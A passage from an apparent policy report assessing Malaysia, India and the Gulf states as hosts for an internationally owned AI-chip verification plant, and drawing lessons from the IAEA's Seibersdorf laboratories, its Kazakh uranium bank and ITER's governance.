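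By November Johari was relying on the agreement himself. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports that the Trade Representative was also considering up to 25 percent if it found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Johari answered that the United States had promised Malaysia 19 percent. He was speaking at a ceremony for a car plant owned by the Chinese company BYD, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*.

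The United States expects to set the final tariff rate in early 2027. Until then, it can threaten a higher rate to press for the security commitments, whether or not Malaysia ratifies them. This part of the tariff investigation excludes semiconductors for now, but Malaysia might still concede to US demands about one plant to protect its exports as a whole.

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to obtain a permit and give 30 days' notice before exporting advanced AI chips of American origin or moving them through the country. The rule addresses an American concern, and Malaysia introduced it while the United States was considering tighter limits on AI chips for Malaysia. A verification plant there would need some of these chips for testing, and would need both Malaysian and American approval before sending any to a laboratory in China.

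### How Malaysia does on the five tests

SilTerra fails the ownership test, but a new plant owned by an international body could pass it, and Malaysia would be a sensible place to build one. Malaysia does roughly 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing, so the plant could hire experienced staff and have its chips packaged and tested in the country. American, European and Chinese companies already work there, which makes equal inspection rights easier to imagine than in most places.

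The same mixture means both rivals could gain covert access to the plant. Australia, a close intelligence partner of the United States, has long flown patrol aircraft from the Butterworth air base, roughly 30 kilometres from Kulim. Chinese companies and engineers are also common in the area.

Malaysia is vulnerable to a supply cut-off because it depends on the same foreign toolmakers as everyone else, but it has an unusual advantage in rare earths. The Australian company Lynas refines them in Pahang state. According to The Business Times' *US-owned startup plans US$600 million Malaysia rare earth refinery*, an American-controlled startup also plans a $600 million refinery, which it hopes to open within three years. That refinery would process material from Malaysian clay, which can contain the heavy rare earths used in strong magnets. These plants could weaken China's hold over spare parts,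 though someone would still have to turn the refined material into magnets and coatings.

Malaysia's weakest point as a host is that its commitments may not last. Within nine months its government called its agreement with the United States void and then demanded the agreement's benefits. That may be clever bargaining over tariffs, but a verification plant would need a government that kept its commitments when the terms became unpopular at home.

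### Dholera and Mohali

Tata Electronics is building India's first large commercial fab at Dholera, Gujarat, with the Taiwanese foundry PSMC, which supplies the manufacturing technology. Singh's *Not cutting-edge, but can Tata's chip fab reduce India's import bill?* puts the investment at about ₹91,000 crore (roughly $11 billion) and lists five process nodes from 110 down to 28 nanometres.

Tata will start with older chipmaking nodes. According to news reports in July 2026, early production will be mainly at 90 nanometres, whereas the group had publicly promoted a 28-nanometre node (Hsiao, 2026, *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*). Tata replied that it had always meant to begin at 90 and 55 nanometres, but *Tata Electronics to Start India's First Chip Fab With 90nm Technology* (Outlook Business) notes that the group's chairman had said in an annual report that it would start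 at 28 nanometres.

The timetable has also slipped. In 2024 Indian ministers spoke of first chips by the end of 2026, but the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, now expects commercial production in mid-2028. Even so, Tata's chief executive told an industry conference in September 2026 that the work was on schedule. The New Indian Express' *Tata Electronics’ Dholera fab, Assam packaging plant on track* reports him saying that about 300 graduates were training at PSMC's fab in Taiwan. Tata was also signing agreements with suppliers, including JSR and Fujifilm, Japanese makers of light-sensitive coatings.

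A verification plant would lose little by starting at 90 nanometres, since chips made at that node are easier to inspect and don't need immersion lithography. But a verification chip that measures 50 square millimetres at 28 nanometres would measure about 500 at 90 nanometres, and making ten million a year would take nearly a fifth of Dholera's planned capacity. Ten million of the simple signing chips would take about 2 percent.

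Tata owns the Dholera plant, so a crisis over Taiwan would do less damage there than at ESMC in Dresden, which TSMC runs. The damage would still be serious if the crisis came before PSMC had finished training Tata's engineers. Packaging is a separate problem because Tata's packaging plant is across the country in Assam, which borders Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. The chips would be safer if Tata packaged them at Dholera.

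The Indian government owns the Semi-Conductor Laboratory at Mohali, in Punjab, which has made chips for decades, with an interruption after a fire in 1989. It works at 180 nanometres, using a process from the Israeli foundry Tower, and supplies processors for Indian rockets and small batches of chips for university designers. Even the simple signing chip would measure about 200 square millimetres at this node. A chip that size would be practical for a few thousand trusted processors in guarded facilities, a role much like IHP's in Germany. In 2025 the government promised about $500 million to modernise the laboratory.

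Chinese inspectors would probably find the Mohali laboratory harder to enter than Dholera. The laboratory serves India's space programme and other strategic users, so the government would have to separate that work completely from a production line where Chinese engineers could examine the machines.

### Non-alignment and a disputed border

India has once before acted as a neutral custodian for China and the United States. After the Korean armistice of 1953, it chaired a commission of five neutral nations that took charge of prisoners who refused to go home. Indian troops guarded more than 22,000 of them, mostly Chinese and North Korean soldiers who had been held by American-led forces. Both countries had accepted India as custodian, although they quarrelled over how it handled the prisoners.

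Nine years later India and China fought a war over their border, which they have never fully agreed on. In June 2020 soldiers clashed in the Galwan valley, and at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died. That April India had begun requiring government approval for investment from neighbouring countries, a rule aimed mainly at China. It later banned many Chinese apps, kept Huawei out of its 5G networks and issued few visas to Chinese engineers.

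Relations between India and China have improved since they agreed on border patrols in October 2024, but Indian officials still distrust Chinese hardware. Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their devices and source code to approved Indian laboratories, largely because of fears about Chinese spying. India therefore has some practice in examining other countries' electronics for hidden functions. To host a verification plant, it would also have to let Chinese engineers examine electronics made in India.

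China can also put pressure on India by restricting exports. In 2025 it held up shipments of rare-earth magnets, fertiliser and tunnel-boring machines, and in August it promised to ease the restrictions as relations warmed. The chip plant at Dholera will use many machines that contain such magnets.

India has also resisted the United States. It kept buying Russian oil after 2022, and Washington raised the tariff on most Indian goods to 50 percent in 2025, partly as punishment. A framework deal in February 2026 cut this to 18 percent, and the Supreme Court's ruling then left a 10 percent baseline. The United States is now proposing 25 percent, or 17 percent if the two countries complete a trade agreement, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026). So India can resist American pressure, but like Malaysia it is bargaining over access to the American market.

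India's signature of the non-binding San Francisco Declaration is weaker evidence of alignment than Malaysia's agreement would be if it took effect. India's border with China is the greater obstacle, because a host that might fight China could not guarantee Chinese inspectors access in a crisis. India therefore does worse on endurance than Malaysia or Singapore. It partly passes on ownership because neither rival holds shares in either plant, but it fails on cut-off. Both rivals would also have to assume that the other's intelligence services, and India's own, could reach the staff.

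### Gulf money and unbuilt fabs

Abu Dhabi has owned a large chip company since 2009, when one of its state funds took over the factories of the American company AMD and turned them into GlobalFoundries. The investment company Mubadala now holds the stake, which was about four-fifths of the shares in 2025. The state fund also hoped to start building a fab in Abu Dhabi around 2012, but it shelved the project.

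Abu Dhabi's seventeen years of ownership have not given it the control over GlobalFoundries' technology that a verification plant would require. The US government can restrict what GlobalFoundries shows its foreign owner and where the company ships its products. Mubadala could sell its shares or finance a new plant, but it could not exempt a GlobalFoundries process from American export law.

More recent plans have gone no further. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC and Samsung had separately discussed building plants in the United Arab Emirates, possibly for more than $100 billion in total. The difficulties included a shortage of engineers, the large amount of purified water that fabs need, and American fears that chips would reach China. TSMC said it had no new investment to announce. That year Saudi Arabia created Alat, a state manufacturing company whose interests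 include chips, and a programme to attract chip designers, who do not need a fab. The country still has no commercial fab.

The Gulf's recent dealings with Washington count against it as a neutral host more than its lack of chip factories does. To get American AI chips, the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides." A few months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, under assurances agreed with the American and Emirati governments.

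In May 2024, Alat's chief executive, Amit Midha, told Bloomberg that the United States had so far asked only for separate supply chains, but that Alat would withdraw from its Chinese partnerships if Washington objected. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting rules.

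Gulf governments now have much more to lose by upsetting Washington. The United Arab Emirates is building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that depends on American chips and is planned to reach five gigawatts. It also joined Pax Silica early in 2026, as The National reports. A US president who wanted something from a verification plant in Abu Dhabi could delay chips for the campus.

China also has some access to the Emirates. In 2021 the Emirates stopped construction at a Chinese-run port terminal near Abu Dhabi after American officials warned that China was secretly building a military facility there. The Emirati air force has since trained with China's in Xinjiang. Neither the United States nor China could be sure that the other's intelligence services would be unable to infiltrate a plant in the Emirates.

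### The Strait of Hormuz

Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route into the Persian Gulf, stopped for several weeks during the 2026 war with Iran, according to The National. Helberg, the head of Pax Silica, said the war showed what happens when ports, cables and shipping routes "become the battlefield".

A plant in Abu Dhabi could probably have kept delivering its chips by air. If each packaged chip weighed two grams, a year's output of ten million would weigh 20 tonnes, which one cargo aircraft could carry. Getting supplies in would be more difficult, because fabs use large quantities of acids, solvents and gases, some of which are hard to move by air. Lorries could bring the chemicals from Fujairah and Khor Fakkan, Emirati ports outside the strait, as long as the ports and roads were safe.

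Water and power would be harder to replace. The Emirates get most of their drinking water from desalination plants, many of them on the Gulf coast, and import gas by pipeline from Qatar. Losing power for even a moment can ruin the wafers in a fab's machines. Several months of stockpiled supplies would keep the fab running if the Strait of Hormuz were blocked, but not if the power station were damaged.

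A closure would also affect plants outside the region. Qatar has supplied about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers, and normally ships it through the strait. Any host would need a reserve or a second supplier. The United States is also a large producer, so replacing Qatar's helium would make the plant more dependent on one of the rivals.

The Gulf's one advantage is that its rulers can quickly grant an international organisation land, money and immunity, as Abu Dhabi did for the International Renewable Energy Agency. Both the United States and China joined that agency, but in January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving. Of the five tests, the Gulf passes only part of the one on inspection, and even that depends on a promise no government has made. It fails on ownership and cut-off, is exposed to both rivals' spies and is unlikely to hold up as a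 host in a crisis.

### What China's behaviour suggests

No Chinese official has publicly proposed or rejected any of these hosts, since nobody has offered any of the hosts a plant. But China treats the three differently enough to compare them.

China has been most willing to deal with Malaysia. A Beijing fund invested in SilTerra and accepted a minority stake, and a Chinese design company bought SilTerra's wafers. Xi visited Kuala Lumpur in April 2025, and Malaysia later joined the AI organisation that China launched in Shanghai. But in November 2025 China's commerce ministry told Malaysia it had serious concerns about the Malaysian trade agreement with the United States. China would probably insist that Malaysia drop its promise to follow American export controls before it trusted a plant there.

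China has been reluctant to share even ordinary manufacturing skills with India. In 2025 Foxconn recalled more than 300 Chinese engineers from its Indian iPhone factories, and Bloomberg reported that Beijing had been discouraging companies from moving technology and equipment to India. China is therefore unlikely to accept India as the maker of chips that monitor its AI industry, at least while the border between them remains in dispute.

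The Gulf states fall somewhere between the other two. China buys much of its oil there and has kept good relations with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia despite their promises to the United States. But G42 removed Chinese equipment at the United States' request, and China has no reason to expect that a Gulf host would refuse a similar request to remove Chinese inspectors from a verification plant.

Malaysia is therefore the only one of the three with much evidence that China would accept it as a host, but the United States might refuse. Washington already requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, and it would be very unlikely to accept SilTerra while a Beijing fund owns 40 percent of the company. The two countries would do better to build a new line in Malaysia under international ownership, and to agree on Malaysia's export-control commitments before ordering any machines.

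## The IAEA laboratories at Seibersdorf

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose members include the United States, China and Russia, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Two of its laboratories, in Seibersdorf near Vienna, analyse the samples its inspectors collect. Austrian police can't search these laboratories and Austrian courts can't seize their equipment, so they are an example of the legal protection a host country could give an internationally owned chip plant. They are a weaker guide to keeping such a plant supplied, because they don't manufacture anything.

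### From a cotton cloth to a result

The site opened in 1962, and eight of its ten laboratories work on subjects such as farming and health, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*. The other two work on safeguards, the IAEA's system for checking what countries declare about their nuclear material. The samples they receive include some from Iran, according to Reuters' *IAEA labs do the meticulous, unsung work behind nuclear inspections* (2018).

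Inspectors take small samples of uranium or plutonium from declared stocks to check the operator's accounts, and they collect dust, which can reveal work that a country did not declare. According to the IAEA, they began collecting dust in Iraq in the 1990s, when they could not take ordinary samples at a bombed nuclear site and instead wiped debris from it with cotton towels.

An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth 10 centimetres square and seals the cloth in a plastic bag. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2016), staff at Seibersdorf give the sample a code that hides the country and place it came from, and screen it for radioactivity. Analysts then search for particles of uranium or plutonium. In one method, a beam of ions knocks atoms off a particle and a magnetic field sorts them by mass. This shows what share of the uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction.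 The share is about 0.7 percent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 percent in most reactor fuel and around 90 percent in weapons. The IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin* reports that less than a trillionth of a gram can be detected.

In January 2023 inspectors took samples at Fordow, an Iranian plant that had declared enrichment up to 60 percent, and some particles contained 83.7 percent uranium-235. Iran blamed brief fluctuations in the enrichment process, and the agency later said that its information did not contradict this. The laboratories could establish the enrichment level but not its cause. An experienced analyst might also have guessed where such unusual uranium came from, so the code only partly protects against bias.

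Seibersdorf analyzes only some of the agency's samples. In 2021 the agency collected more than 470 environmental samples and sent about 80 percent of them to outside laboratories, leaving no more than about 100 for its own. There are also about 600 samples of nuclear material a year, according to an older IAEA fact sheet. In 2025 the network had 26 outside laboratories, in 13 countries and at the European Commission, according to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The United States, China and Russia all have some. Member states run and pay for these laboratories and charge the agency very little, according to the conference paper *Accomplishing the Mission*.

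The agency can send cloths from the same place to several laboratories and compare the results. It also runs regular exercises in which laboratories measure the same material, to check their accuracy. A government that told its laboratory to falsify a result would first have to identify the right sample, and another laboratory's result might contradict the false one.

The IAEA rebuilt its two safeguards laboratories between 2009 and December 2015. *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016) calls this the largest capital project in the agency's history. It cost about €80 million and finished on time. TSMC's plant in Dresden will cost more than 100 times as much, so the agency's record with buildings provides little evidence about whether an international body could build a fab.

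### What Austria promised

The IAEA and Austria signed their headquarters agreement in December 1957, and no other government is a party to it. A second agreement, signed in 1982 and in force since 1985, extended the same protection to the Seibersdorf laboratories. Several terms of the 1957 agreement, which the agency published in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), would be useful to a chip plant.

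| Austria's promise | Use to a chip plant |
|---|---|
| Officials enter only with the director general's consent | The host could not search the production floor |
| Nobody may requisition or confiscate IAEA property | The host could not take over the plant in a shortage |
| Import and export bans do not apply to goods for official use | The host could not hold up chips for either rival |
| IAEA rules for the site override conflicting Austrian law | The plant could forbid spying that the host's law allows |
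| In a power or water shortage, the IAEA ranks with essential government agencies | The plant would be among the last to lose supply |
| Nobody may intercept official messages | Design files would have legal protection in transit |

If Austria disputes one of the agency's rules, the rule stays in force until three arbitrators decide. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two pick the third. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice picks the third. Staff have immunity for their work, though the agency can waive it. The agreement ends only if both parties consent or the agency moves its headquarters out of Austria. Austria can't cancel it alone, which makes it much better protection than Malaysia's unratified trade agreement.

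The IAEA's *The Text of an Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1990) makes exceptions for safety. Either side can ask for a joint inspection of the laboratories, and Austrian officials may enter without permission if the agency can't control a dangerous accident. Fabs use poisonous and explosive gases, so any host would want the same right of entry. A spy could enter with the fire brigade, so the overseers would have to treat every chip on the line at the time as suspect.

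The export clause would be harder to copy within the European Union. Austria signed it almost four decades before joining. EU law governs exports of goods with military uses, so Germany or France could not make the same promise today without the EU's agreement.

None of these terms binds a supplier's government. The laboratories use a large mass spectrometer from CAMECA, a French company with an American owner. If France or the United States refused to license the export of spare parts for it, Austria's promise not to seize the machine would not help. American export rules contain an exception for equipment that the IAEA uses in safeguards. A chip plant would need a similar exception, guaranteed by treaty, that covered hundreds of machines and their servicing for decades.

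Member states fund the agency through yearly contributions that depend largely on the size of their economies. The United States pays about a quarter, and China is the next largest contributor. Both sit on the 35-member Board of Governors, which appoints the director general with the approval of the full membership. The director general appoints the staff, and the agency's statute forbids them to take instructions from any government. A chip plant organized this way would have no shareholders, but a large contributor could still weaken it by paying late.

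### Cameras, seals and detectors

Outside suppliers make most of the IAEA's equipment. Private firms build devices under contract, and member states pay for much of the development through support programmes. In mid-2025, the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 registered items, which had cost more than €259 million. In the year to June 2025, the agency awarded a contract for a new handheld radiation detector, and Germany's programme delivered the detector's software. The United States handed over a system for measuring uranium in storage cylinders.

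Some of this equipment also belongs to the people under inspection. A nuclear operator and the IAEA may share a camera or detector because two sets would cost more and take up more space. National and regional safeguards authorities supply some of the cameras for joint use, according to the agency's 2025 report. The agency has to make sure that its partner can't alter the readings. A surveillance camera can sign each picture with a secret key, so any later change will show, and inspectors can check its housing for signs that someone has opened it. The agency also asks outside specialists to try to defeat new seals and cameras before it relies on them.

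These precautions do not establish that every chip inside a camera is free of tampering. Nuclear inspectors have therefore worked for decades without the assurance that a verification plant would provide. They can do so partly because a camera is only one of several checks. If someone blinded it, inspectors could still count the fuel, examine the seals and take swipe samples. Most inspected countries would also find it very hard to tamper with a chip in a German or American factory.

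The United States and China could more plausibly do that to each other, and the IAEA has never had to deter them. As recognised nuclear-armed states, both choose which civilian sites to open to its inspectors, and it does not inspect their weapons programmes. The closest test came between 1996 and 2002, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to design a detector that would confirm the presence of weapons plutonium without revealing a warhead's design. The country that owned the plutonium wanted to be sure the detector would not reveal secrets, and the inspectors wanted to be sure its readings were accurate. Engineers built prototypes, but the three parties never put the system into use.

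### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has owned a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019. Countries can apply to buy low-enriched uranium from this bank if their supplier cuts them off, so they have less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make weapons material. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, enough for one large reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and its adviser Warren Buffett provided the first $50 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan brought the total to $150 million, meant to cover the first ten years.

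The host agreement, printed in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), gives the uranium much the same immunity the laboratories have in Austria. The IAEA pays Kazakhstan one euro a year for storage. Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and local staff, while the agency pays for the uranium, its own equipment and most transport. If Kazakhstan broke the agreement and the agency had to move the bank abroad, Kazakhstan would pay for the move. That is a real deterrent for a bank of at most 60 steel cylinders, but moving a fab would mean years without production, so a treaty would have to add much larger compensation.

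A Kazakh company, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, looks after the cylinders. Its workers and Kazakh safety inspectors may approach them without the director general's consent, but Ulba must record each visit and report it to the IAEA. The agency can also fit its own locks and seals. A chip plant could record its maintenance engineers' visits in the same way, but the engineers would need to touch the machines, and a log of visits would not show what they had changed.

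Kazakhstan is landlocked, so shipments have to cross other countries. The IAEA's board approved a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, and China later signed one too. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The IAEA LEU Bank* calls both agreements crucial to the bank's operation. The agency also contracted with the Russian company TENEX and the Kazakh company KTZ Express for transport, according to AKIpress (2019). Neighbours that could have blocked the bank gave it specific promises in advance, and a chip plant would need the same from the governments of toolmakers. Those governments would have to promise much more than a transit country, which only has to let a train through.

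*LEU Bank / First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational* (Dalton, 2019) reports that the first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019. The board had approved the bank in December 2010, so it took almost nine years to open a warehouse for a product already on the market. No country is publicly known to have drawn on the bank. The agreement between Kazakhstan and the IAEA lasts ten years and renews automatically, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*. The first term ends in January 2027, counting from the agreement's entry into force.

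Buyers must be in compliance with their safeguards agreements and can't re-export the uranium without the IAEA's consent, according to AsiaNews (2015). A similar compliance condition would be dangerous at a chip plant. Either rival could accuse the other of cheating and demand that deliveries stop, and without new chips there would be less evidence to settle the accusation. The plant should have to keep delivering until both sides have formally ended the treaty.

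Running the bank also doesn't involve production, the hardest part of a chip plant's work. The IAEA bought the bank's uranium from French and Kazakh companies and has never enriched any itself. Uranium keeps for decades, and many laboratories can check its composition.

### Disputes over the agency's neutrality

Austria's promise to keep the agency's messages private did not stop other countries from listening. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had intercepted calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, and Iranian diplomats. Officials were looking for material to help remove him, but they failed. A leaked American cable from October 2009 described his elected successor, Yukiya Amano, as "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, including senior appointments. The cable is an American diplomat's account and doesn't prove that Amano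 favoured the United States in office, but China would still remember it when the rivals chose the head of a chip plant.

Iran made its most serious accusations against the agency in June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) had recently assessed Iran's past and present nuclear work at the board's request. On 12 June the board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials said the report had given Israel a pretext, and some accused the agency of passing on secrets. Rafael Grossi, the director general, replied that the report contained little new and that the decision to attack was political. He also said his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

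Iran suspended cooperation in July and the inspectors left. The IAEA (2025) reported that Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures on 9 September, and that by November inspectors had regained access to almost all the undamaged sites. Iran had still not accounted for the bombed sites or the nuclear material there. The IAEA (2026) reported that Iran was still withholding the required reports and access in March 2026.

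The dispute was mainly about what governments did with the agency's findings, so accurate measurements could not settle it. An organization that made verification chips could avoid some of this trouble by letting another body judge whether anyone had broken the treaty. It would also need to consider its director's ambitions. Argentina nominated Grossi for UN secretary-general in November 2025, and the United States and China can each veto a candidate. A treaty could bar the plant's director from seeking such a position for several years.

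China has had its own dispute with the IAEA. In July 2023 the agency found that Japan's plan to release treated water from the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant met international safety standards. China rejected this finding and banned Japanese seafood when the release began. In September 2024 it agreed to move towards lifting the ban, after Japan accepted wider monitoring under the IAEA in which Chinese scientists could take their own samples. Some imports resumed in 2025, but China stopped them again that November during an unrelated quarrel with Japan over Taiwan. China evidently gives more weight to IAEA measurements when its own experts can repeat them.

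### What a chip plant could copy

| Test | Laboratories | Uranium bank | Chip plant on the same terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Pass | Passes | Passes |
| Covert access | Exposed, but others can repeat the work | Exposed, but uranium is easy to check | Exposed, and chips are hard to check |
| Cut-off | Pass in part, since others can take over | Passes in part, through its stockpile | Fails without promises from suppliers' governments |
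| Inspection | Pass | Passes | Passes if both rivals have equal access |
| Endurance | Pass | Too early to judge | Uncertain |

The network of laboratories may be more useful to copy than the building at Seibersdorf. Laboratories in the United States, China and several other countries could examine sample chips labelled with codes that hid which data centres the chips were meant for. A second laboratory cannot repeat the work on a chip that has been ground down, but it can examine a neighbouring chip from the same wafer, made with the same masks. Other safeguards would be needed against swapped chips, because the neighbouring chips might be genuine even if the sample had been swapped.

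The overseers could also slip altered chips into the samples. If a laboratory found 45 out of 50, they would know that it recognised about 90 percent of that kind of change. At that rate, if one chip in a thousand were sampled and 1,000 altered chips were in circulation, the laboratory would have about a 59 percent chance of exposing the attack, compared with 63 percent for a perfect laboratory. The overseers would still not know how well the laboratory handled kinds of changes that nobody had thought to plant.

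Such a network could start before any plant existed, using chips from an ordinary foundry. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked every nuclear site in a country, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker also finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, whereas earlier IAEA inspections missed secret sites, most seriously in Iraq. The agency gained wider powers only after that failure. A chip treaty might not survive a similar failure, so the rivals should look for weaknesses on trial chips first.

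## ITER and CERN

The IAEA buys most of its equipment, but the states behind ITER and CERN had to build huge machines together. ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release useful amounts of energy. Its seven members include the United States, China and Russia. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, has 25 member states, not including the United States or China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ITER kept Russia as a full partner, while CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia.

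### Shares and votes at ITER

Europe pays almost half of ITER's construction costs because it is the host. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States share the rest equally, according to ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). Each of them pays about 9 percent. Europe takes part as one member through Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community.

ITER's founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), puts a council of all seven members in charge. The council must be unanimous to appoint the director general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a new member. On lesser matters, such as the annual budget, the members try to reach consensus and, if they can't, hold a vote weighted by contribution. The United States, China and Russia can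 therefore each block a new director general or a larger total budget.

The ITER treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Since October 2017, ten years after it took effect, any member except Europe has been free to withdraw, but would still owe its full share of the construction costs. Licences that members had already granted to each other would also remain valid. A chip plant could copy both rules, so that a rival that withdrew would still pay its share of construction and could not revoke the other members' right to use its technology.

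The treaty is weaker on disputes. Members have to discuss them and can ask for mediation, but arbitration requires the consent of both sides. Given the conflicting rulings over Nexperia, a chip plant would need a tribunal that either rival could use without the other's consent.

The treaty also expires before the reactor is likely to finish its work. It lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and sets aside the last five for shutting the reactor down. The most important experiments are currently scheduled to start in 2039, when the shutdown should already be under way. The members can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but they have to agree unanimously by October 2036, so any one of them could refuse or ask for something in return. A verification plant should keep running unless the members decide to close it, so that no single member can end it by refusing an extension.

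### Paying in parts

An in-kind contribution is made in finished parts instead of money. Each ITER member has a domestic agency that orders parts from the member's own companies and delivers them to France. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the members pay little in cash.

This arrangement makes ITER easier to defend at home. Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) says that US law requires the US share of ITER's high-technology manufacturing to be at least as large as the US share of the cost. By December 2023 the American part of the project had sent more than $900 million to industry and over $500 million to national laboratories. The recipients were in 46 states, so a member of Congress who votes against ITER may hurt a local employer.

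Local jobs didn't always protect ITER's budget. In December 2007, two months after the ITER treaty took effect, Congress cut the planned American contribution for the next year by more than three-quarters. It restored the funding a year later and has paid every year since. American funding for a chip plant created by treaty would depend on the same annual vote, unless the members paid several years in advance.

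Members also wanted to learn how to make the parts, so the treaty divided even single components among several countries. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) describes how members divided the work on the reactor's magnets. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of the niobium-tin wire needed for the largest magnets. Nine suppliers in China, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. Europe then built ten of the large D-shaped coils and Japan nine, including a spare. Making all the magnets took about 17 years.

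The divertor, which removes heat and waste from the bottom of the reactor, has 54 sections. Japan makes the outer targets for each section, Europe the inner targets and the frame, and Russia the dome between them. The parts go to China for assembly and then to France. Without the Russian domes, the Chinese assembly line couldn't finish any section.

### What the split cost

The first plans had ITER's construction ending in 2016. The 2016 schedule moved the first test to 2025 and fusion with deuterium and tritium, ITER's intended fuel, to 2035. The 2024 schedule drops the brief first test and has research beginning in 2034, the magnets reaching full energy in 2036 and deuterium-tritium fusion starting in 2039. The new plan costs an extra €5 billion, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024).

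Two kinds of defect in the reactor required long repairs. Its steel vacuum chamber consists of nine sectors, four made in South Korea and five in Europe, which workers have to weld together. Some of the sectors' edges were the wrong shape, and repairing them took three years and ended in 2026, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The cooling pipes on the thermal shields had also begun to crack from corrosion, and engineers replaced them all.

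It is hard to say how much of the delay came from splitting the work. ITER Organization's *Summary of Presentation by Pietro Barabaschi, ITER Director-General* (2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, poor quality and optimistic planning, but not to the division among members. The Congressional Research Service lists the number of partners among the causes but does not estimate its effect. A project with a single owner could also have had corroded pipes. Some of the extra cost, such as the roughly $1 billion for changing the material of the reactor's inner wall, had nothing to do with the split.

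The split makes the total cost hard to know. In 2008 the US Department of Energy expected the American contribution to cost $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion in 2023 prices, and it now expects $6.5 billion. If that is 9 percent of the project and the other members' costs were similar, ITER would cost about $72 billion. Adding the two published increases to the original estimate gives only about $20 billion. The figures measure different things, because each member pays its own factories and keeps its own accounts. The members of a chip plant would find it just as hard to tell whether they were paying fair shares.

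Work has gone better under the new schedule, though that schedule had already added years to the project. ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reports that the project was slightly ahead of plan and under budget in 2024 and 2025. Workers lowered the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core into place on 28 July 2026, almost half a year early. The last sector of the vacuum chamber reached the site on 2 October, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026), and the last section of the core should be in place by mid-2027. The council has broadly accepted the new schedule, but as of 2025 it had approved the costs only through 2028, and national governments still had to agree.

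A chip plant couldn't absorb delays like ITER's, because verification chips would have to keep pace with new AI chips, whereas ITER has no rival product to keep up with. A fab is also less suited to national quotas than a reactor, because engineers adjust each machine to the ones before and after it. If the treaty reserved the etching machines for one country's companies and the deposition machines for another's, engineers would have to make those machines work together even if better ones were available.

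### Secrets, peaceful use and immunities

ITER's members must license what they invent for the project to one another, free of charge for public fusion research and on fair terms for commercial fusion. The ITER Organization, which builds and runs the reactor, can use a supplier's pre-existing trade secrets to operate and repair the supplier's parts, but it has to keep them confidential. The other members have no right to see these secrets, and the supplier need only make its best efforts to sell those members a licence or the finished part.

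This rule is sensible for a reactor, but on a chip line it would stop the rivals from checking each other's work. Suppose China supplied an etching machine whose maker kept its recipes and control software secret. The plant's staff could run the machine, but American inspectors couldn't tell whether the software changed its settings for certain wafers. An American inspection machine with secret software would be just as bad for China, since it might be programmed to overlook a particular alteration. A chip plant should refuse any machine, even a donated one, unless both rivals can examine its recipes and software.

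The treaty's clause on peaceful use allows members to use material, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and bars them from passing these to others for weapons. It also says that nothing in the treaty obliges a member to transfer anything "contrary to national export control or related laws and regulations". A member can therefore withhold a promised part by controlling its export, without breaking the treaty. If a chip treaty contained the same exception, the United States or China could lawfully stop the plant by changing its export rules.

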